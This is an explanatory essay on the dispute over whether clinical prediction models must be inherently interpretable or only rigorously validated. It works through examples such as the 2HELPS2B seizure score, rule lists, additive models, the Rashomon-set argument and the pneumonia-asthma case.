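# Whether clinical AI needs inherently interpretable models or only rigorous validation

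## The dispute and its terms

Clinical prediction models use facts about a patient to estimate, for example, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or how likely a seizure is in the next day. Doctors have used simple ones for decades, mostly as point scores. Many newer ones are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using past cases. Doctors, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what would justify relying on such a model. Some hold that people must be able to follow how the model reaches its estimate. Others think good tests showing that it works are enough, and there are several other positions.

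The 2HELPS2B score, a medical tool that is very easy to follow, estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will have an epileptic seizure, including one without convulsions. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. A neurologist looks at an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gives two points for brief bursts of fast rhythmic discharges and one point for each of four other features. A history of seizures adds one more point, so the total ranges from 0 to 7. A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, 1 means about 12%, and 2 or more means above 25%.

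A neural network that rates mammograms, by contrast, puts the brightness of every pixel in a breast X-ray through many layers of arithmetic and returns a number for how suspicious the image is. The radiologist sees the image and the number, but no intermediate steps that a person could check by hand. A doctor who disagrees with a seizure score of 3 can find the point that seems wrong, whereas one who disagrees with the mammogram network can only look at the image again or ask how often the network has been right. Swedish researchers have tested one such network in a large randomised trial.

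People can inspect how the seizure score adds up its inputs, though not how most of those inputs were recognised. Most are *concepts*, meaning properties with a human name, such as "lateralized periodic discharges" on an EEG or "irregular margin" on a mammogram, and somebody has to recognise them. In the study by Hsiao and colleagues, a neurologist reported on each recording and an epilepsy specialist reviewed the report. Neither could have written down every step involved in recognising a pattern. The mammogram network both recognises the concepts and combines them.

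### What a test measures

Hsiao and colleagues applied the score to 670 recordings from 560 patients in the medical intensive care unit of a Taiwanese hospital. This is how the recordings divide by score and by whether the patient had a seizure during the hospital stay:

| | Seizure | No seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more | 303 | 44 |
| Score of 0 | 34 | 289 |
| Total | 337 | 333 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags, here 303 of 337, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the tool does not flag, here 289 of 333, or 87%.

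Those figures make the score look more accurate than it is. A seizure before the recording both earned the patient a point and put the patient in the seizure column, which happened for 295 of the 303 recordings in the top left cell. The score flagged 8 of the 42 recordings in that column where the patient had no earlier seizure. Counting only seizures after the recording is a fairer test. Hsiao and colleagues also did this, leaving out 26 recordings that showed a seizure in progress. A seizure followed within a day in 86 cases, and all 86 had scored at least 1.

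But a seizure followed within a day after only 26 of the 218 recordings that scored exactly 1. If the ward sets its alarm at 2 points instead, it avoids 192 false alarms but misses those 26 seizures, which lowers sensitivity for the coming day from 100% to 70%. Hsiao and colleagues still judged 2 the better cut-off. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off chosen, whereas the *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes performance over every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

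*External validation* means testing a finished model on patients from places or times that did not supply its training data. The Taiwanese study is a fairly demanding example because the score's developers had built it for continuous EEG monitoring, and Hsiao and colleagues tested it on routine recordings that mostly lasted 20 to 30 minutes. But they used existing hospital records, so their study can't show whether patients do better on a ward that uses the score. Showing that requires a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the tool and compares patients' outcomes.

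### What it means to follow a model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a *black box* as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. The mammogram network is the first kind, and would remain a black box even if its maker published every number in it. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, is only the second kind. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it well enough if the company released it.

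An *inherently interpretable model* is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow the computation that produces its output. The appropriate restriction depends on the field. For tables of patient data, it is often a limit on the number of terms, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Elsewhere, it might be a rule that predicted risk may never fall as some measurement rises. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models that people understand completely to models with one or two light constraints, and declines to give an all-purpose definition.

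A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the black box. Babic, Gerke and colleagues describe a common approach in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Developers train a second, simple model to imitate the black box's predictions rather than to predict patients' real outcomes, then present it as the explanation. The black box still makes the predictions. For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the output.

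*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. This is a stricter standard than agreeing with the model's answers. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending. Most of them use age and criminal record and make no explicit use of race, but both correlate with race in Rudin's data. An imitation model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and it would be wrong about how the original model reaches them. The explanation of an inherently interpretable model is faithful because it is the computation itself.

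That still leaves the word "follow" rather loose. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining any of them, and drew the distinction that much of the later literature relies on. On one side is transparency, which comes in three senses:

- *Simulatability*: a person could take the patient's data and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation. The seizure score passes. A linear formula with thousands of inputs fails, and so does a very deep decision tree; Lipton points out that a compact neural network may be more transparent than either.
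- *Decomposability*: each input, number and calculation has a plain meaning of its own. Plain meanings can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may come out positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: the training procedure is well understood, for instance because someone can prove that it always settles on one solution. This matters more to the people who retrain a model than to a doctor at the bedside.

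Post-hoc interpretability, by contrast, requires only that someone can give a sensible account of an output after the fact, whether or not the account describes how the output was produced. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this way. For all anyone knows, doctors may reach a diagnosis by one process and explain it by another. A hospital that accepts such explanations as sufficient therefore has no grounds for rejecting black-box models, but if it required every calculation to be traceable, it would have to reject its own consultants too.

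A decade later, researchers still do not agree on the terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by Lipton's three senses and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Babic and colleagues strictly distinguish "interpretable" models (readable from the start) from "explainable" ones (a black box with an explanation added). Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, use the two words interchangeably. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, use "explainable AI" to cover both small decision trees and saliency maps. Articles for and against explainability may therefore disagree about less than their titles suggest.

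### How the dispute came about

The demand that medical software explain its advice predates today's neural networks. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program dosed very well, according to the introductory note to Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. But Swartout (1983) argued in *XPLAIN* that good results are only part of what earns trust. Physicians can ask a human expert whether some factor was considered, and they expect the expert to show sound medical principles behind the answer. He concluded that a consulting program must likewise be able to explain what it is doing and justify why. The argument took its present shape in 2019, when Rudin's paper appeared in a journal and the philosopher Alex John London published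 a defence of accurate black boxes in medicine. In 2021, Babic and colleagues criticised post-hoc explanations, as did Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, while McCoy and colleagues argued that machine learning can be evidence-based without being explainable.

Swartout's demand was stricter than most of what people ask for now. In 1979, medical students and fellows tried the Digitalis Advisor and asked the experimenter questions about it. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could print its steps in English, but this would not have explained the recommendation, because its designers had left the medical reasoning behind the steps out of the code. Swartout compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.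 His remedy, XPLAIN, generated the advisor automatically from a store of medical facts and a store of treatment methods, and recorded which facts had led to which steps.

The seizure score also falls short of this standard. Anyone can see that a history of seizures earns one point, but the score includes no medical reason for assigning one point rather than two. A doctor can see what a readable model does, but has to bring the medical knowledge to judge whether it is reasonable.

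### Where people stand

Rudin wants interpretable models by default. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin allows that some task might need a black box, but reports never having encountered such a task and calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard go further in thinking that a less accurate model that clinicians understand may sometimes help patients more than a more accurate one that clinicians ignore or misread.

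London would accept a black box that has passed proper tests, as would McCoy and colleagues. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls London's view reliabilism. Its rationale, as Grote describes it, is that medicine should be consistent and judge machine learning by the same standards of evidence as its other interventions, and doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain. Proper testing would demand more than most AI devices on the US market have undergone, since Babic and colleagues note that most got there by showing equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

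Others would keep the black box and add explanations to it. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, concede that such explanations only approximate what the model does. They argue that an approximation can still help clinicians anticipate the model's behaviour and tell its good outputs from its bad ones. (Joshua Hatherley is an author of both papers. The earlier one was a good deal cooler about post-hoc methods and concluded that they could not yet overcome the problem of opacity. The later one calls them useful but no "silver bullet".)

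Cinà and colleagues regard the choice between testing and explaining as a false dichotomy. They think every tool should be thoroughly evaluated, and that how much explanation it needs depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need none, while a tool that predicts complications may need a good deal if doctors are to weigh the reasons behind its predictions. They also say that developers should prefer a simple, readable model whenever possible, which puts them closer to Rudin than their defence of post-hoc methods would suggest.

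Rudin and the advocates of validation both distrust post-hoc explanations, so the positions in this dispute don't fall on a single line from "explain" to "test". Babic and colleagues show this most clearly. They want regulators to stop asking for explanations and to ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, which is close to London's position. Yet they exempt interpretable models from their main criticism and would insist on them for some decisions. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one, they would have it use an interpretable model from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of a fair procedure.

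Rudin and London disagree over a narrower range of cases than the titles of their papers suggest. In the passage that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote, London applies the phrase "lethal prejudice" to a blanket preference for simpler models when they are less accurate and have no demonstrated benefit that makes up for it. When a readable model performs as well as the black box, Rudin would require the readable one, and London's objection doesn't apply. Much of their dispute is therefore about the factual question of how often readable models perform as well.

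The remaining disagreement is about how much a test result can establish. Lipton observes that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and reading it adds nothing. People ask for more when they suspect that the test left out something they care about, or that conditions in the clinic will differ from those in the test. Rudin and co-authors, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), add the case where the reported performance figures are themselves in doubt, which leaves reading the model as the main check. They don't promise that reading a model will make people trust it more, and it may just as well give them reasons to distrust it.

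## Models that can be read in full, and what they cost in accuracy

The readable models common in medicine are point scores, if-then rules, and sums of curves. All three work on tables with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. A computer fits them to past cases, much as it would fit a neural network, but it searches only among models short or simple enough for a person to follow. Much of the dispute between Rudin and London depends on how much this restriction reduces accuracy.

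### Scoring systems

A machine-learning program called RiskSLIM selected the items and points for the 2HELPS2B seizure score, which looks like the hundreds of point scores physicians have drawn up by hand. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the program selected from 24 candidate variables using data from 5,427 continuous EEGs of 4,772 patients.

Rudin gives the quantity that RiskSLIM makes as small as possible:

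(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢSᵢ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ), where Sᵢ = Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ and every bⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10

Here n is the number of patients, xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j for patient i (usually 1 for present and 0 for absent), and bⱼ is the number of points for variable j. Sᵢ is the patient's total, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The part before the plus sign is the *logistic loss*. It is close to zero when a patient's total strongly predicts the true outcome, and it grows as the total more strongly predicts the opposite. The rest adds a fixed penalty, λ, for every variable with a nonzero number of points, so a variable stays in the score only if it improves the fit by more than λ.

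Whole-number points are easy to add at the bedside, but a good set of them is hard to find. Ordinary logistic regression can adjust its coefficients by tiny amounts for as long as the fit improves, which isn't possible with whole numbers. With 24 variables and 21 possible point values for each, there are about 5 × 10³¹ combinations. Rudin reports that fitting an ordinary regression and rounding its coefficients tends to produce inaccurate scores.

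Take an invented patient, a man in intensive care after a stroke. He had a seizure on the way to hospital and has not fully woken since. A neurologist reads the first hour of his EEG and fills in the score:

| Item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure (2 points) | None | 0 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges, or either of two related patterns (1 point) | Present on the left side | 1 |
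| A pattern that repeats more than twice a second (1 point) | No, about once a second | 0 |
| "Plus" features, meaning extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of the pattern (1 point) | Fast activity | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves (1 point) | None | 0 |
| Earlier seizure (1 point) | Yes | 1 |
| Total | | 3 |

The Hospitalist lists the seizure risk for each total: under 5% for 0, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for 1 to 5, and over 95% for 6 or 7. This patient's risk is therefore 50%. The percentages fit the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. Struck (2020) found that the EEG must run for one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1 and 24 hours for anything higher before the remaining risk falls below 5%, so he should stay on the monitor for at least a day.

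Suppose a colleague thinks the fast activity is only muscle twitching picked up by the electrodes. The total drops to 2 and the risk to 27%, but the recommendation is still 24 hours, so the two doctors don't need to agree. If the "seizure" on the way to hospital also turned out to be a faint, the total would be 1 and the recommendation would fall to 12 hours. Anyone can work this out in a few seconds without a computer.

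The score had an AUC of 0.819 in the data used to build it, with an average gap of 2.7% between predicted and observed risk. In the Taiwanese test by Hsiao and colleagues, 12.0% of the cases that scored 1 had a seizure within a day, matching the predicted rate. But the AUC alone doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making the score readable. Measuring that requires fitting a black-box model to the same patients.

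### Rule lists and trees

A *rule list* is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that matches determines the prediction. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. In a *decision tree*, each answer leads to another question until the path ends in a prediction, called a leaf.

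Programs that look for the best short model of either kind minimise a simple sum:

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

Size means the number of rules or leaves. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Older tree-building programs pick the best-looking question at each step and prune afterwards, so they may end up with 200 conditions where five would have done equally well. When such a tree performs badly, the analyst can't tell whether short rules are unable to fit the data or the program missed the right ones. CORELS, the program that produced the arrest rules, uses a set of theorems to discard most of the possible lists without examining them, then searches the rest completely. It can therefore certify that no other rule list has a lower sum of error and length penalty on the training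 data. This took less than a minute for the arrest data from Broward County, Florida.

### Additive models

Scores and rules usually cut a measurement such as blood pressure into bands. A *generalized additive model* keeps the whole range:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms of the form fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each f with a single input is a curve learned from the data, which a person can view on a graph. To follow a prediction, the reader finds the patient's age on the age curve, notes the height, does the same for every other variable and adds up the heights. Terms with two inputs, which can be drawn as coloured maps, allow for cases where, say, a fast heartbeat means something different at age 20 than at 80. Designers generally stop at pairs because few people can make sense of a picture with three inputs. Researchers reading a model of this kind noticed that it lowered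 the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests, as a rule of thumb, additive models for large sets of medical records with continuous measurements, trees and rule lists for categories that interact in complicated ways, and scores for situations where people need to memorise the model. These forms aren't equally readable. Every part of an additive model with fifty curves has a plain meaning, which makes the model decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could calculate its prediction in their head.

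### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin says that on structured data, after ordinary preparation, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between neural networks or large collections of trees and much simpler methods such as logistic regression or rule lists. Structured data here means tables in which each column is informative by itself, such as age or the number of past strokes. Many people assume that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. Rudin reproduces a well-known graph from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises, but nobody had made the graph from data, and its axes have no units.

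Rudin denies only that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is a narrower claim than the word "myth" suggests. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, also grants that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in very small models. A hospital that insists on a score short enough to fit on a card may well lose accuracy that an additive model with thirty curves would have kept.

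Rudin also argues that reading a model can make the next version more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and then reprocessing it. The most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful variables. A team with a black box can also clean its data, though it gets fewer clues about where to look.

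On the Broward County data, the short rule list from CORELS had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score that uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence that courts don't need to buy a secret formula. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS from surveys, not with a standard machine-learning method, so we can infer little from this result about how a rule list would compare with a well-trained neural network.

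### Why a readable model probably exists

There is also a mathematical reason to expect good simple models, which Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, set out. It starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that shows four conflicting accounts of one murder. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models that come close to the best one:

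R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, f\* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin that counts as "close".

Rudin and colleagues' main example is a loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. They tried seven methods on it, with AUCs from 0.757 to 0.806 and uncertainties of around 0.02 to 0.03 on each figure. A readable additive model had the highest AUC. A decision tree with seven leaves got about 72% of cases right, as did an eight-layer neural network. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and Rudin and colleagues say the contest's organisers believed that no accurate readable model existed.

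A large Rashomon set contains many good simple models if every complicated model in F has a simple model within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. A large set has room for many non-overlapping balls of radius δ. The centre of each ball is a model in F, so each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many good simple models as the number of balls that fit inside it.

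Rudin and colleagues think the set is often large in medicine because medical outcomes are noisy. Whether somebody has a heart attack in the next five years, for example, depends on many factors that no dataset includes. This noise makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new patients, so complicated models overfit more easily and analysts have a reason to choose simpler ones. Past a certain point, a more complex model captures little more of the real pattern in the data.

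None of this guarantees a good simple model for a particular hospital and disease, because the argument depends on the supposition about δ. Trees can approximate almost any function if they may grow large enough, but a tree that a doctor can read has perhaps ten leaves, and the nearest such tree may be too far away to fall inside the set. Existing tools for measuring the set don't settle the matter either. A program called TreeFARMS can list every sparse tree that performs nearly as well as the best sparse tree for a dataset, but it will still return a long list if the best sparse tree is much worse than the best neural network.

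The theory gives analysts a reason to look for a readable model, but they have to fit some to find out whether one is good enough. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, since a different form of model or more careful preparation of the data might have worked. CORELS, for example, can rule out a better rule list on the training data, but not a better additive model.

Having many good models also limits what a doctor can learn from reading one, because that model may not reflect how the disease works. On the loan data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled the column showing how much of their credit borrowers had already used. This raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but didn't change the additive model's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues see having many good models mostly as an opportunity, because medical staff can choose the one that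 agrees best with what they know.

### What happens on clinical tables

*Interpretable Machine Learning* says even logistic regression is often hard to beat on tabular data, citing 2019 work by Christodoulou and colleagues. Readable models do less well in some recent clinical comparisons.

Many hospitals score patients' risk of falling with the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, whose designers did not derive its points from patient data. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) refitted the points using about 34,000 admissions to three hospitals. They kept the tool's form and cut-offs, allowed no negative points, and required that an older age band never earn fewer points than a younger one. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a black-box model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees,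 each correcting the errors of those before it. The AUC was 0.86 for the existing tool, 0.91 for the refitted score and 0.94 for XGBoost, so refitting closed more than half of the gap between the existing tool and XGBoost.

XGBoost's winning AUC of 0.94 means that it is very good at predicting which patients the staff protected from falls. Only 498 of 54,207 hospital stays included a fall, and staff take precautions with the patients they worry about, which hides how likely those patients were to fall. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore labelled patients by the precautions. A patient was high-risk if staff had consistently used at least six targeted measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation, in each three-day window, and low-risk if they had used no more than one.

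The results for actual falls are less encouraging. Of the 498 stays with a fall, the existing tool put 183 in its highest category and the refitted score put 249 there. But the refitted score also put 12,922 stays without a fall in that category, up from 7,115 with the existing tool. A ward could have caught more falls with the existing tool by lowering the cut-off, which would also have caused more false alarms. The breakdown by actual falls doesn't include XGBoost, so it can't show which model predicts falls best.

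Any nurse could see from the refitted points that a fall in the six months before admission, which earned 5 points in the old tool, now earns 0. Perhaps the other items already account for past falls, or staff don't base their precautions on that history. Somebody should ask why before using the score.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues argue that the readable score is also more stable. When they varied the number of precautions that made a patient high-risk, no item's share of the total points moved by more than 2.9 percentage points, while the importance of needing help to move ranged from 11% to 35% in XGBoost. But they measured importance in XGBoost with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each variable pushes the predictions up or down. Shares of points and shares of SHAP values are different quantities, so I would not rely on this comparison.

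Two further comparisons come from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, who tested ten standard methods on an intensive-care task and on predicting depression from substances in the blood. Half of the patients in each test set had the condition, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results with 3,000 training patients, next to those above:

| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best black box |
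|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | AUC | 0.806 (additive model) | 0.799 (support vector machine) |
| Precautions against falls | AUC | 0.91 (refitted score) | 0.94 (XGBoost) |
| Intensive care | Accuracy | 75.8% (piecewise linear model) | 75.2% (XGBoost) |
| Depression from blood | Accuracy | 65.2% (additive model) | 68.8% (LightGBM, similar to XGBoost) |

The black box is clearly ahead on two of the four tasks, by about three points each time. The gap on depression may be due to the inputs. The level of one substance in the blood is probably less informative about depression than the number of past strokes is about the next stroke, so the depression inputs are further from the naturally meaningful features that Rudin has in mind. The amount of data also seems to matter. With 500 training patients, the additive model and XGBoost were level on depression, at about 62%, and the gap opened only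 with more data. Rudin's claim holds up well as advice not to assume a trade-off, but readable models do not always match black boxes.

*Tabular foundation models* might widen the gap. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without being trained from scratch. None of the comparisons above includes one. If such a model did much better on some task, a model would need higher accuracy to be in the Rashomon set, and simple models that used to qualify would drop out.

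### Images, signals and free text

A single pixel or EEG voltage reading means nothing on its own, and neither, usually, does one word of a doctor's notes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that neural networks have the advantage on such raw data. Limiting the number of inputs doesn't make a model of this data readable, even if an image model uses only five pixels. The paper suggests networks that show meaningful intermediate steps or compare parts of an image with known examples, and maintains that these need not lose accuracy.

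The seizure score avoids the problem by having a neurologist interpret the raw signal. This takes a substantial amount of the neurologist's time, and Hsiao and colleagues say that even in developed countries, hospitals underuse continuous EEG monitoring because they lack staff and money.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote doubts that simple models can replace deep learning in much of health care. Grote distinguishes *strong* interpretability by design, meaning a regression or a small decision tree, from the *moderate* kind, which builds readable components into a neural network. The studies in which machines first matched specialists at diagnosing from images all used deep learning. Grote thinks a regression or a tree is unlikely to match a network on tasks where the network does astonishingly well. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) take Rudin's side of the dispute, but they concede in *Machine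 Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that scores and rules a physician can work out by hand may lack accuracy on complex data such as scans or gene activity.

Grote nevertheless prefers interpretability by design to the alternatives, mostly in the moderate form. One reason is that impressive benchmark results can come from overfitting, so a more constrained model that scores a little lower might perform better in other hospitals. Another is that researchers can use a complicated model to discover which patterns matter and then build a simpler one around them. If it comes down to a choice, Grote would take a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs stably over one that performs extremely well under some conditions but can fail badly under others. That preference is a judgement about which risks to accept, but whether interpretable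 models are more stable is an empirical question, and Grote asks for more studies to show the clinical benefit.

Moderate interpretability also makes it harder to maintain Rudin's sharp distinction between models designed to be readable and explanations added afterward. Grote asks whether a component in a network's last layers that highlights parts of the image is really more faithful than a similar component placed on top of a finished network. A hospital can infer from the phrase "readable by design" when the developers added the readable part, but not how much of the computation that part covers.

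### The work it takes

Readable models take a lot of work to make. Searching for a good one is computationally hard, as with the whole-number scores, and somebody with medical knowledge has to decide what "readable" should mean for the task and prepare suitable variables. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues, for example, needed nursing and rehabilitation specialists to review 30 kinds of precaution and decide which 12 were targeted. People who can read a model also tend to find problems in the data, and fixing these delays the work but improves the result. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, but admits that many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

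Xu and colleagues try to get some of this expertise from a language model. Their system first summarises the training data statistically, and the language model adds knowledge about the variables, including sensible medical thresholds. The language model then writes a short program of if-then rules or points. The system repeatedly runs the program on patients, reports the errors back and prompts the model for a small revision, keeping every version. The language model never classifies the test patients itself. In one run, the first version flagged almost everybody, with a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 15%, and version nine was the first to reach a reasonable balance.

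The results are mixed. Xu and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the condition. With only ten training patients, their language model's rules had the highest F1 on both tasks, once they excluded a method that labelled every patient positive. But on a test set where half the patients are positive, labelling everyone positive gives an F1 of 0.667, higher than the 0.623 the rules scored on depression. The depression rules were 53% accurate, slightly below logistic regression. On the intensive-care task, the rules were 64% accurate after ten patients, while no other method exceeded about 58%. With 3,000 patients, the rules were the least accurate method on depression, at 56%.

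A language model's medical knowledge can apparently make up for a lack of data, but it is a poor substitute for fitting a model when data is plentiful. The rules may also be easier to update. When Xu and colleagues simulated a change in how hospitals define sepsis, the system revised its old rules using 40 new patients, and anyone could see in the code what had changed. The revised rules caught 89% of cases but cleared only 29% of patients without sepsis. Each version also comes with written medical reasons, which are closer to what Swartout wanted than anything in the seizure score. However, a language model wrote the reasons, so a doctor still has to check them.

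### No agreed test for readability

All these comparisons assume that people can tell which models are readable, but people mostly judge this by intuition, which a regulator can't audit. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test. The developer divides the model into parts, states what each part does, and gives evidence that each statement is true. The developer then does the same for the way the parts combine, level by level, until the statements cover the whole model. The model is inherently explainable if every part and every combination has a statement that the intended audience can understand and verify.

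A reader can easily understand a regression with five variables in full. With 10,000 variables, each coefficient is still simple to describe, but saying that all 10,000 add up doesn't usefully explain how they combine. Such a model might still be understandable if the variables fell into sensible groups, such as laboratory values and medications. An ordinary neural network has no obvious parts to describe, because each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Merry and colleagues calculate that even a toy network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to search for meaningful ones.

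They applied the test to PREDICT, a heart disease risk model used by roughly a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. It has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. They wrote statements for each predictor, for four groups of predictors and for the whole model, and concluded that PREDICT passes.

Merry and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a developer can use it to prove that a model is explainable, but failing it doesn't prove the opposite. Whether an explanation is understandable still depends on the audience, but people now disagree about particular written statements, which they can check one at a time. Merry and colleagues also point out that a model can pass and still be wrong about the world, because the evidence concerns only what the model does.

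### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin makes two proposals to lawmakers. The stricter one would ban black boxes that an interpretable model can match. Selling such a black box could count as false advertising. Companies would object because it is hard to charge per use for a formula that fits on a card. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help. The milder proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task.

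Under the ban, officials would have to decide whether 0.91 is "equally good" as 0.94 and which models count as interpretable. Both the ban and the reporting rule also depend on somebody searching properly for a readable model, and a company selling a black box has little reason to try hard. Rudin answers that a company that made a careless attempt would risk criticism, but critics can show that a better readable model exists only if they have access to the data. Still, the reporting rule doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for readability. A hospital choosing a fall-risk model would see both figures and could ask what the labels behind them meant.

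## Whether reading a model finds errors that testing misses

The best practical reason to read a model is that the usual test can reward a mistake. Developers generally train a model on a random part of their records and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the records contain a misleading pattern, both parts contain it, so a model that picks it up scores higher than one that doesn't. A bigger test set only makes the higher score more certain. Caruana (2017), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a talk that even a model with data from a million patients, excellent inputs and an AUC of 0.95 isn't safe to use on real patients until a human expert can understand and edit it.

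### The asthma rule

The argument goes back to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the two datasets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers still chose logistic regression.

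*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned readable rules and concluded that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. But the predictions were meant to help decide whom to send home, and an asthmatic patient at home gets no intensive care.

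The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. But they were reluctant to use the networks because of what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too, and nobody could look inside it to check.

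For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with additive models (sums of curves). The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 facts about each. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another) | 0.849 |
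| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The best model had 56 terms, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An editor can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other 55. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one also keeps the average predicted risk about the same.

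The records can't supply a corrected value for the asthma term because most of the asthmatic patients in them had intensive care, so a doctor has to choose one. The corrected model will probably also do slightly worse on the 4,352 test patients, who received the same care as the training patients, so a developer who judged the model by AUC alone would undo the correction.

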